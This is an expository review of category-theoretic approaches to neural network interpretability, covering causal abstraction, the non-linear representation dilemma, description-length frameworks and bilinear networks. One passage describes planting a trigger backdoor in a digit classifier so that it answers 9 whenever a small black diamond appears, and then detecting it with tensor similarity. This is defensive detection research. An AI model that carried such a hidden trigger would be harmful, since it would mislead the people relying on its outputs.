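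Even in this tiny model, the concrete interpretation is incomplete. Duneau and colleagues assigned meanings to a few states, such as north and south, but a qubit has infinitely many others. After "follows", the two qubits may also be entangled, so neither person has a separate state to interpret. Tull and colleagues recognise this general difficulty with quantum models and suggest training additional measurements to translate a quantum state into ordinary categories.

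The models' vocabularies also included at most nine verbs, all with exact meanings. Duneau and colleagues plan to train on larger collections of real text. A parser would still supply the circuits, but designers would generally not build in facts about the words. Verbs such as "support" or "challenge" have no handwritten solution to compare with a trained box, so it will be much harder to tell whether the box has learned the right meaning.

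## Causal abstraction in categorical form

Unlike DisCoCirc's circuits, most networks don't have labelled parts. Tull and colleagues suggested checking whether an opaque network at least behaves like a readable model. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already developed such a check for trained networks, based on causal abstraction. Since 2025, two pairs of researchers have restated causal abstraction in category theory, and another group has found a serious weakness in it.

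### Swapping a partial sum

The check starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. The algorithm is written as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes. The researcher also needs a map from the network's activations (the values of its neurons for a given input) to the algorithm's variables.

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations thought to represent S with their values from a run on a source input, such as (4, 5, 7). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 12, because S changes from 3 to 9 and c stays at 3.

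Three networks that all add correctly can respond differently to this swap:

- In the first network, two hidden neurons hold a + b and c, and the output is their sum. Copying the first neuron from the source run gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted.
- In the second, the neurons hold a and b + c. Copying the first gives 4 + 5 = 9, and copying the second gives 1 + 12 = 13. No map can save the hypothesis, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same hidden values but different values of S.
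- In the third, the neurons hold h₁ = 2S + 3c and h₂ = S + 2c, and the output is h₁ − h₂. Copying either neuron alone gives a wrong answer (30 or −8). But 2h₁ − 3h₂ always equals S, and 2h₂ − h₁ always equals c. The researcher can convert the base values (15, 9) to S = 3 and c = 3, replace S with 9, and convert back to (27, 15). The output is then 12.

The third case requires an invertible map, so that the researcher can edit S and convert the result back to neuron values. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find such a map among rotations, which are linear. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

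### The commuting square

A Markov category is a category whose arrows are processes that may involve chance. Processes can run in sequence or side by side, and their inputs and outputs can always be copied or discarded. Running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. A process is deterministic if copying its output gives the same result as copying its input and running the process separately on each copy. Doubling a number is deterministic, but a random operation such as dropout is not.

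In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) treat a causal model as a functor between Markov categories. The first category contains diagrams with one box per variable, and each box has input wires from that variable's direct causes. The functor assigns a set of values to each wire and a possibly random rule to each box. To compare two models, they match each high-level variable with a group of low-level ones. An abstraction is then a natural transformation τ whose deterministic components translate low-level values into high-level ones.

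For the first adding network, the square for the output looks like this:

```
h₁ = 9, c = 3  ──── network ────→  12
      │                            │
      τ                            τ
      ↓                            ↓
 S = 9, c = 3  ─── algorithm ───→  12
```

The square commutes if both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same result, which is the naturality equation for τ. This must hold for all values of h₁ and c, whereas a single swap tests only one pair. A second square, from a and b to S, commutes if h₁ translates to a + b. An intervention replaces some rules and leaves the others unchanged, so if both squares commute, the network and the algorithm agree under every intervention on S.

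With this definition, Englberger and Dhami recover several earlier ones, including Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction, which assigns a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level variable. They also show which simplified causal graphs remain consistent under interventions. A graph can be simplified by merging variables or by deleting a variable that directly affects at most one other. Deleting a common cause isn't allowed because it would hide why its effects are correlated. They prove that conclusions drawn from the simplified graph using Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions, also hold for the detailed graph, even with unobserved common causes. Anand and colleagues had proved this for graphs simplified only by merging.

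Reversing the direction of τ gives a second kind of abstraction. The original kind allows two values of a variable to be grouped only if they have the same effects, while the reversed kind requires the values in a group to occur in the same proportions whatever their causes. For example, if an advertisement changes how many people in a group vote yes, but not which people are more likely to do so, a model of the advertisement's effects needs only the group's total number of yes votes.

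Englberger and Dhami also relate their definition to mechanistic interpretability. The third adding network mixes S and c across its neurons, so they relax the functor to allow variables that don't line up with individual neurons. They relax it further for networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions. Under this relaxed definition, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations using a longer list of features, is a search for an abstraction whose features can be changed independently. This restates the aim of a sparse autoencoder but does not suggest how to train a better one.

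### Mapping queries down and interventions up

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) starts from the compositional models that Quantinuum uses to define interpretability. It adds a list of queries to each model, such as "What is the output if someone sets S?", and defines an abstraction as a natural transformation between the queries of two models.

A downward abstraction sends each high-level query to a low-level one. In the first adding network, it sends "set S" to "set h₁" without specifying a value. An upward abstraction sends specific low-level interventions to high-level ones. For example, it sends "set h₁ to 9" to "set S to 9".

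The upward version is useful when many low-level interventions have the same meaning. In an example from Lorenz and Tull, the high-level model divides 99 voters into three groups of 33 and records only each group's total of yes votes and whether the petition passes. There are 33 ways to set a group's total to 1, one for each member who could cast the only yes vote, and an upward abstraction can send all 33 to the same high-level intervention.

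They show that both kinds of abstraction compose, and that filling in specific values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one, provided every high-level value has a low-level counterpart. Researchers had usually presented causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental for many of the definitions they unify:

| Definition | What has to agree |
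|---|---|
| Exact transformation | A chosen set of interventions, without matching individual variables |
| Constructive abstraction | Every way of setting the high-level variables |
| Interchange abstraction | Only settings that arise from running the model on other inputs |
| Counterfactual abstraction | Several "what if" scenarios that share the same background conditions |
| Distributed abstraction | Constructive or interchange abstraction after an invertible change of coordinates |

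For the adding network, interchange abstraction covers values of S from 0 to 18, the possible sums of two digits. Constructive abstraction also covers setting S to 1,000. Englberger and Dhami had left open whether exact transformations would fit their framework, and the upward form now accommodates them.

### Matching the mechanisms

The definitions in the table compare how models respond to queries. Lorenz and Tull also introduce component-level abstraction, which maps every high-level component to a diagram of low-level components and requires a commuting square for each. For causal models with a constructive abstraction, they call the result mechanism-level abstraction.

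The difference appears if the first adding network has two more neurons. Both hold a, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. These two terms cancel, so the network still agrees with the algorithm under every intervention on S. For example, setting h₁ to 9 gives 9 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 12. But the network's diagram contains routes from a to the output that bypass S, and the algorithm has none. The network therefore satisfies constructive abstraction but not mechanism-level abstraction.

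Lorenz and Tull's main theorem is that, for deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction extends to the mechanism level exactly when the matching of variables is "simple". A matching is simple if every route from the neurons of one high-level variable to those of another passes through the neurons of the second variable's direct causes. Models with random parts need a stricter condition, which also prevents two high-level variables from sharing a hidden low-level source along such routes. The voting example meets both conditions. They also show that mechanism-level abstractions can be defined from the mechanisms and the overall diagram, without mentioning interventions.

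According to Lorenz and Tull, the earlier definition by Englberger and Dhami needs a correction, after which it becomes a case of mechanism-level abstraction. The main theorem of the 2025 paper equates the categorical definition with agreement under interventions, but for the corrected definition this agreement is necessary but not sufficient, as the network with the two cancelling neurons shows.

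The wiring condition is very strict for ordinary networks. In a fully connected layer, the neurons outside the group chosen for *S* also receive *a* and pass information to the output. Training rarely sets the weights on these connections to exactly zero, so a route around *S* almost always remains unless a change of coordinates removes it. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether the abstractions that matter in practice satisfy their condition.

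Neither paper tests a trained network. Englberger and Dhami report no experiments. Lorenz and Tull give definitions, theorems and worked examples, and take first steps towards explaining quantum circuits by classical causal models. Mechanism-level abstraction is a new concept with a useful theorem, but it has not yet led to new findings about a trained model.

### When the map does the work

A fourth adding network shows how the swap test can mislead. Its three hidden neurons hold n₁ = a + b + c, n₂ = 100a + 10b + c and n₃ = 0, and its output copies n₁. The network computes the total in one step. No linear map passes the test for S, because no weighted sum of these neurons equals a + b for all inputs.

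A non-linear map does pass. Let d be the last digit of n₂, which equals c, and define new coordinates

S = n₁ − n₃ − d, C = n₃ + d, K = n₂.

The map is invertible, since n₂ = K, n₃ = C − d and n₁ = S + C. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives the neuron values (6, 123, 0), so S = 3, C = 3 and K = 123. Replacing S with 9 and converting back gives (12, 123, 0), and the output is 12, as predicted. The prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs made of digits. If d is the tens digit instead, the test appears to show that the network first computes a + c. In both cases, the map separates the partial sum from the total, which the network never does.

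*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some invertible map matches them perfectly under interchange interventions. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that no layer loses information about the input. It also assumes that every answer remains reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm, with a spare neuron in each layer.

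A single real number can encode countably many cases, so each new coordinate in the proof can store the whole hidden state, including whatever value the algorithm needs. A swap may produce a combination of coordinates that never occurs in a normal run. The map can send this combination to any unused hidden state. Sutter and colleagues choose one from which the remaining layers produce the right answer, so the map in effect contains a table of answers.

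They also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, which are trainable and have an exact inverse. In the first task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output true when the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the accuracy for two candidate algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

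The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should answer "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot be using the algorithm, so the map must have supplied the solution.

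A third algorithm for the vector task, which stores the first vector, stayed near 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. In the language task, the maps failed on test sentences with names that were not in the training sentences. The digit map has a similar weakness. For the input (1, 2, 12), n₂ is 132, whose last digit is 2, so the map gives S = 13 instead of 3. A map that works only on familiar cases may therefore pass on ordinary test examples, but testing on a different kind of input can expose it.

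### Do the categorical conditions help?

Lorenz and Tull's definition of distributed abstraction allows any deterministic, invertible change of coordinates, linear or not, that keeps inputs separate from the other variables and creates no causal loops. The maps in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues meet these conditions because they transform one layer at a time and leave the inputs unchanged. The determinism condition excludes only random maps, not complicated ones. Englberger and Dhami do not require linearity either.

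The component-level condition is stronger and excludes the kind of map that the proof constructs. In that construction, spare coordinates carry earlier values forward, creating routes from the inputs to the output that bypass S.

The digit map, however, satisfies even the component-level condition. In its coordinates, S depends only on a and b, C depends only on c, and the output is S + C. K stores all three digits but isn't connected to the output. Every square commutes, and the wiring matches the algorithm. With the tens digit, the same is true of the rival algorithm that starts with a + c. The condition doesn't help because it applies to the wiring after the change of coordinates, and the map can create that wiring.

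Allowing only linear changes of coordinates would exclude the digit map, but it would not always leave a single algorithm. If the hidden layer copies a, b and c and the output adds them, linear maps can match the network with algorithms that start by computing a + b, a + c or b + c, and all three matches satisfy the component-level condition. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this in some cases, such as language models that represent the days of the week on a circle.

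In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while complex maps did well from the start. This suggests that linear maps capture something the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. They recommend using linear maps when there is good reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Neither categorical definition measures this complexity, so neither distinguishes a map that performs the computation itself from one that only relabels what the network computes.

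## Interpretation as compression: the 2026 framework

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) quantify the complexity of an explanation, which both categorical definitions of causal abstraction leave out. They start from the compositional models that Quantinuum uses and measure complexity by description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. The best explanation is then the shortest one from which a reader could still reconstruct what each part of the model does.

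### Explaining the parts and explaining the behaviour

Let D be a model's diagram and F the functor that assigns a function to each box in it. Gauderis and colleagues define an interpretation as two mappings into a collection of human-understandable terms. I_S explains the boxes of the diagram, and I_C explains functions. The two have to agree:

I_S = I_C∘F.

Explaining a box directly must give the same result as finding the function it computes and explaining that.

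This fixes a weakness in Tull and colleagues' definition, which made labels depend only on the diagram. Labels now depend on functions, so two boxes that compute the same function must get the same explanation. For example, if two attention heads both copy the previous word, labeling one "grammar" and the other "memory" because they are in different layers violates the condition.

Using I_C alone causes the opposite problem. Applied to a whole network, it describes what the network does but not how. It would describe both a network that first computes a + b and one that first computes b + c as "adds three digits".

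The condition is easy to satisfy, however. A researcher can choose any I_C and use the equation to define I_S. If I_C describes everything as "a mathematical function", the two mappings agree perfectly and explain nothing. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a requirement called compositional faithfulness. There must be a reconstruction map I* that turns explanations back into functions, such that

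d(F(f), I*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

for every box f that the interpretation explains. Here d is a distance between functions and ε is the tolerance. For example, a box that computes 2.01x might have the explanation "doubles its input", which I* turns into 2x. For inputs between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.01. The researcher chooses d, and can have it cover only typical inputs or include interventions, in which case the explanation also has to be causally correct.

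Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing the parts necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true when ε is zero, but otherwise later boxes can magnify the errors. If the next box multiplies by 1,000, an error of 0.01 becomes 10. A researcher who allows a tolerance therefore has to limit this magnification or test the whole model separately.

### Two costs and a bound

Under the minimum description length principle from statistics, the best hypothesis minimises the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. Gauderis and colleagues treat the model's function as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. The first term is the explanation's complexity, and the second measures what the explanation leaves out. Because researchers have the network's exact weights, they can set a limit on the second term and minimise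 the first, rather than having to trade one against the other.

Nobody can directly count the bits in a person's understanding, so Gauderis and colleagues use two substitutes, written here as Rep and Int. Representation complexity is the cost of writing down the wiring and the function of each box:

Rep(M) = L(D) + Σ L(F(f)),

where L is length in bits and the sum runs over the boxes. Interpretation complexity is the cost of the dictionary that translates those functions into human terms:

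Int(M) = L(I_C restricted to the functions and spaces in the model).

A map that does the network's computation itself would take many bits to write in the dictionary. Three digits have 1,000 combinations, and a partial sum between 0 and 18 takes 5 bits, so a table of partial sums takes 5,000 bits. A linear map on three neurons has nine weights, which take 72 bits at 8 bits each. The map that extracted a digit from one neuron is harder to rule out by length, because "take the last digit" is a short instruction. "Take the tens digit" is about as short, so the two false accounts of that network would have about the same description length. The true account, that the network adds all three digits at once, needs neither instruction and should be shorter than both. Gauderis and colleagues do not work through such a case.

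Their main theorem states that the explanation is never longer than the two costs combined:

L(I_S(D)) ≤ Rep(M) + Int(M).

The proof has two steps:

1. The agreement condition gives I_S(D) = I_C(F(D)). The model's function and the dictionary therefore determine the explanation, so L(I_S(D)) ≤ L(F(D)) + Int(M).
2. F preserves composition. The wiring and the functions of the boxes therefore determine the function of the whole, so L(F(D)) ≤ L(D) + Σ L(F(f)) = Rep(M).

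Substituting the second inequality into the first gives the theorem.

To reduce the bound, a researcher can look for a refinement, which replaces the diagram with another that computes the same function. Formally, a refinement is a functor R from the old diagrams to the new ones with F = F′∘R, where F′ assigns functions to the new boxes. A refinement is compressive if it does not increase Rep. The combined cost then stays the same or falls exactly when

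Rep(M) − Rep(M′) ≥ Int(M′) − Int(M).

Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. It follows from the definitions by rearranging an inequality. A refinement that saves 80 bits of wiring and weights is worthwhile if the dictionary grows by no more than 80 bits.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. An exact refinement leaves F(D) unchanged, so I_C gives the whole model the same explanation as before. The refinement only makes that explanation easier to reach through the parts. This could still help a researcher, who has to understand a large network piece by piece.

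### The assumption behind the guarantee

Gauderis and colleagues also state conditions under which compression is guaranteed to help. The guarantee depends on the code, meaning the rule that assigns a length in bits to each model. They call a code comonotonic if a model with a shorter description is never harder to interpret:

if Rep(M′) ≤ Rep(M), then Int(M′) ≤ Int(M).

With such a code, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion, because its left side is at least zero and its right side is at most zero. The result depends on the assumption that the code's ranking of models matches human understanding.

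Gauderis and colleagues hope that such codes exist because of a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. A code could reflect this by giving shorter descriptions to models that are sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical. The guarantee is conditional, so, as they point out, none of their formal results assume the conjecture. But finding out whether a particular code is comonotonic would require measuring how hard people find different models to interpret, which the code was supposed to make unnecessary.

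They also argue that if no compressive refinement can be found under such a code, the model's parts have no simpler interpretation. In practice, a failed search could also mean that the search was poor or the code was wrong.

Splitting a diagram's boxes into simpler ones adds wiring, which could make the diagram unmanageably large. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into a polynomial number of pieces with a few inputs each. This rules out exponential growth, but a polynomial number can still be in the millions, and a trained network need not compute its function using those pieces.

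Researchers who work on trained language models have similar doubts about choosing a code. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that looks for short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. The paper calls the length of these descriptions "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation itself, and says there is no reason to believe its way of encouraging simplicity is the best one.

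### A classifier in three versions

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate representation complexity with a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and returns four scores, two for animals and two for colours. Three wires carry 8, 24 and 32 of the input features. Their encoding uses 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
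| One dense map | 3 | 4 × 64 = 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Shared hidden layer | 10 | 4 × 32 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 36 = 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Separate colour path | 9 | 4 × 32 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 32 = 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

In the second version, a box turns the first 32 features into four hidden numbers. The animal box takes only these four numbers as input, while the colour box takes them and the other 32 features. In the third version, the colour box no longer receives the hidden numbers, which removes one wire and eight weights.

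This last step preserves the function only if those eight weights are zero or have a negligible effect. If one of them is 0.5 and the hidden number it multiplies is 4, removing it changes a colour score by 2, which could change the answer. Gauderis and colleagues say that the two computations are separate in the learned functions and only look entangled in the wiring, which amounts to the same condition. But removing the weights lowers the bit count by 80 whatever their values, so a researcher has to check faithfulness separately. The first step cuts the animal scores off from the last 32 features, so 64 weights of the dense map must also be zero or negligible.

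Gauderis and colleagues describe the code as naive and not comonotonic, and say its constants matter less than the direction of the change. This holds for the last step, which removes both wiring and weights. But the first step removes 48 weights and adds seven boxes and wires. If each box or wire took 64 bits instead of 16, the totals would be 2,240, 2,304 and 2,176, and the first step would lengthen the description.

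Under this code, a change that hides how the network works can also shorten the description. Because everything is linear, one 2 × 32 map can replace the hidden layer and the animal box. That leaves seven boxes and wires and 128 weights, for a total of 112 + 1,024 = 1,136 bits. The function is unchanged and the description is by far the shortest, but it omits the four hidden numbers that the network computes. The exact definition of refinement forbids this merger, because each original box must correspond to something in the new diagram that computes the same function. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues relax the definition and compare only the functions of the whole models, which allows the merger.

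### Five levels of interpretability method

Gauderis and colleagues classify existing methods by how closely the new diagram has to follow the original network:

| Level | Example | What has to match | What the method cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Post-hoc | Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer | No new diagram | Differences between mechanisms that compute the same function |
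| 1. Architectural | Studies of individual attention heads | The diagram is the network's own | Functional units that cross the architecture's boundaries or are only part of one component |
| 2. Piecewise | Transcoders, which replace a layer with a sparser substitute | The function of each component | Regularities that span several components |
| 3. Global | Attribution graphs, which trace influences through a substitute for the network | Only the function of the whole | Which original component is responsible, unless a further assumption links the two |
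| 4. Intrinsic | Weight-sparse transformers, trained with most weights at zero | Nothing | How any existing model works, since the method studies a new one |

Suppose a network stores half of a partial sum in one layer and half in the next. A level 1 study examines the layers as they are and has no unit that corresponds to the sum. A level 2 method can simplify each layer but has to reproduce each half separately. A level 3 method can represent the sum as a single feature, but a further argument is needed to show where the original network stores the sum.

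Users of these methods will learn little from the classification. Gauderis and colleagues describe researchers as already moving from single neurons towards methods that depend less on the original architecture, and the limits in the last column are familiar reasons for that move. The table is still useful as a checklist. For example, someone who draws a level 3 graph and then says that layer 12 performs a certain step needs to justify connecting the graph to that layer. One possible justification is that a transformer's layers add their outputs to a shared running total, which makes their contributions easier to separate.

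An explanation's level also does not show how much of the model it covers, because researchers can study a weight-sparse model in different ways. Circuit analysis starts from a known behaviour and looks for the weights responsible, so it can miss weights that belong to no named circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead examines single weights without first choosing a behaviour to explain.

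The parsimony criterion could in principle help people choose between methods, but they would have to apply two methods to the same network and compare the total number of bits each one needs, including the bits for its dictionary. Gauderis and colleagues don't do this, and their paper tests no trained network. It gives sizes for the classifier but no weights. The framework contributes definitions and a possible objective for future software, but so far it mainly redescribes existing methods.

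### Reading the weights of bilinear networks

Gauderis and colleagues suggest making the framework practical with tensor networks, which are string diagrams whose boxes are arrays of numbers. Some of these researchers had already helped build interpretability tools based on tensor networks.

The simplest case is a bilinear layer. In an ordinary layer, a nonlinear function such as max(0, x) switches hidden units on or off depending on the input, so the weights alone don't show how the inputs combine. A bilinear layer instead computes two linear maps of the input, Wx and Vx, and multiplies them entry by entry. Any output of the layer is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs, xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q. An eigendecomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites this as

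λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each direction vᵢ contributes separately, with strength λᵢ. For example, the product x₁x₂ becomes (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. With inputs 3 and 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. The description is exact for every input, and it is also short if only a few of the strengths are large.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with bilinear layers and examined the weights. In a classifier of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the strengths for each digit were large, and the corresponding directions looked like pen strokes or whole digits. The leading directions were also similar between training runs. When the researchers trained without added noise, some directions were concentrated on stray pixels, a sign of overfitting.

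They tested whether these directions were causally important by designing masks from the weights, without running the model. Adding a mask to images made the classifier mistake them for a chosen digit more often than adding a scrambled version of the same mask did. This is new knowledge about a trained model, though the model is very small.

They also tried a published challenge to find the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. A single direction in its weights revealed the rule, which was to answer "true" for images that resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or its negative.

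Pearce and colleagues studied a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and found a circuit that handles negation. When the text contains a word like "not" together with signs of negative sentiment, the circuit makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Predictions based on two directions had a correlation of 0.66 with the activity of the circuit's output. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

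They also studied models with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most output features, two directions predicted the feature's activity with a correlation above 0.75 when it was active. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the models' activations, so this analysis did not rely on weights alone. How simple the layer appeared also depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one test on the largest model, training the autoencoder for 16 times as many steps raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15.

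### From one layer to a whole network

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses string diagrams to extend the analysis to stacks of bilinear layers, called χ-nets. Each layer multiplies pairs of its inputs, so three layers can compute products of up to eight input values. At each point in the network, the paper's algorithm keeps the directions that matter most to the final output and removes the rest.

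The framework was applied to a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. About 70% of the hidden dimensions could be removed without reducing accuracy. The first two layers were nearly linear and mostly added up simple patterns such as edges, which the last layer combined in more complicated ways.

The comparison with a layer-by-layer analysis is the best evidence here for studying how parts compose. After the network's first linear map, a standard decomposition of the separate parts gave about 83 effective dimensions, while the new algorithm, which accounts for the rest of the network, gave about two. Much of the separate parts' apparent complexity had little influence on the output.

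In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) address faithfulness by computing the similarity of two models' functions directly from their weights, for networks built from additions and multiplications. The score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, even if the two models arrange their weights differently. The framework needs this kind of distance. The calculation is equivalent to comparing the models' outputs on random inputs from a normal distribution.

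One of their tests used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained a house-number classifier to answer 9 whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%. The researchers then measured how sharply each method separated versions of the model saved before and after they introduced the backdoor:

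| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last method did best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, but in this test it needed earlier versions of the model for comparison. It would therefore be more useful for monitoring training than for finding a backdoor in a single model of unknown origin. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied it to a two-layer language model, where it showed sharp transitions during training that other measures blurred. They note that they have shown how to detect changes, but have shown less thoroughly how to trace them to particular components.

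All these methods require a special architecture. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) instead trained a bilinear autoencoder on the activations of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model with 0.8 billion parameters. A standard sparse autoencoder represents each feature as one direction. Theirs can combine several directions, so a single feature can capture a curved or clustered group of related words. One such feature responds to particular years, and another separates uses of "said" by context. Combining directions reduced the reconstruction error in every layer tested.

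When the researchers varied the sparsity setting, however, individual features agreed only 15–50% between autoencoders, while the overall subspace agreed more than 90% for similar settings. The autoencoders thus find a stable subspace but divide it into different features. For a method based on description length, many dictionaries may therefore be about equally good. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether altering these features changes what Qwen writes, so the features' causal role is unknown.

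### What the architecture costs

| Model | Cost of the bilinear version |
|---|---|
| Language model, about 30 million parameters, same data | Loss of 1.337, against 1.321 with the standard SwiGLU layer |
| The same model, same training time | Loss of 1.337, against 1.336 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters, converted by further training | Loss about 0.05 higher than with further training alone |
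| House-number classifiers with one to four layers | Accuracy 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Language model, about 500 million parameters | About 4% more training batches to reach the same loss |

The first three results are from Pearce and colleagues. The fourth is from the χ-net paper, though its abstract claims equal accuracy. The last is from *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (2026), a blog post by Riggs, a co-author of the work on tensor similarity. Riggs's model replaced both softmax attention and the feed-forward layers, and replacing the attention caused nearly all the performance penalty.

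Riggs estimates that, overall, the bilinear versions are between 15% worse and 10% better than a standard transformer. Their attention had about 10% more parameters. Smaller bilinear models did much worse than standard ones, possibly because Riggs started from code tuned for softmax attention. The regrouping used in linear attention also works for bilinear attention, but with vectors of length 128 it requires fewer multiplications only when sequences are longer than about 16,000 positions.

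These drawbacks are small enough that a developer who badly needed an interpretable model might accept them. So far, the benefits are harder to demonstrate in models large enough to be useful. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods and describes their contribution to it as "not efficiency but description". The framework's central assumption is that people find models with shorter descriptions easier to understand, but none of the studies of bilinear networks measured this.

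## Would the same results have come without category theory?

Pearce and colleagues explained their digit classifier with ordinary linear algebra, and researchers only later used string diagrams in that line of work. Several other useful results have a similar history. If ordinary algebra could have produced all of them, category theory has so far given machine learning little more than a vocabulary.

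### The redescription objection

Researchers in the field have made some of the best statements of this objection. Gavranović called restating equivariance with a monad a trivial step. Gauderis and colleagues concede that one can frame any model compositionally, and that doing so is "only useful when oriented toward a specific goal".

Every neural network fits into Para, so showing that a particular network fits is not informative. PyTorch can also express every neural network, and it is not considered a theory of them. A fit is informative only if the language excludes some networks that people might otherwise have built. Gauderis and colleagues nevertheless write that categorical frameworks have demonstrated their usefulness in model design, and cite the position paper and the study of 14 attention mechanisms. These are weak examples, because no network was trained for the position paper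 and the 14 mechanisms only matched standard attention.

The objection also applies to results that proved useful, because ordinary mathematics can usually express them. The condition behind the log-semiring layer is ψ(a + b) = ψ(a)·ψ(b), which takes only introductory algebra to read. Streaming attention needs a few running totals. The equations for the manipulator came from database theory. One can build the same layer, kernel and training objective without using the words "functor" and "monad".

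Being able to restate a result without category theory doesn't show that people would have found it without category theory. Any statement about complex numbers can be rewritten as one about pairs of real numbers, but complex numbers still help people find results they would otherwise have missed. The best evidence on what people would have found without category theory is independent discovery. Linear attention, FlashAttention, PathGNN and causal abstraction all existed before anyone derived or restated them with categories.

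### The defenders' replies

Dudzik, Veličković, Gavranović and Lessard argued for categorical deep learning in December 2025 in the podcast *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory*. The host compares deep learning to alchemy, which made real advances without a foundation, and categorical deep learning to a search for the periodic table. That comparison sets a high standard, because Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table and predicted the properties of the missing elements, and chemists found three of them within about 15 years. Khatri and colleagues filled gaps in a table of attention mechanisms but did not predict which mechanisms would work better.

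One speaker argues that categorical definitions lead people in the right direction even when they have no clever idea of their own, and gives the example of deriving equivariance by treating a group as a category. The speaker adds that such definitions often match ones that experts had already found independently. This is a good reason to trust the method in areas that no expert has explored, but it also means that the definitions were often already available without category theory.

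Veličković's account of the group's research is better evidence. The researchers started from symmetry groups and first dropped the requirement that every operation be reversible. This led them to monoids and to their results on asynchronous networks. They then dropped the requirement that any two operations can be composed, since a program can pass its output only to a function that accepts that type, and this led them to categories. Asking which assumption to drop next gave them research questions, a benefit missing from the objection, but it doesn't show that they needed categories to answer them.

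Dudzik gives carrying in arithmetic as an example of a basic operation that he thinks designers of graph networks have overlooked. Adding 1,112 to 8,888 gives 10,000, because a carry passes through every digit. Adding it to 8,788 gives 9,900, because the carry stops at the 7. A graph network normally sends a node's whole new state, but a digit that now reads 0 doesn't show whether anything was carried. Sending the change in the digit isn't enough either, because a digit goes from 9 to 0 if you add 1, add 11 or subtract 9, and the carries are 1, 2 and 0 respectively.

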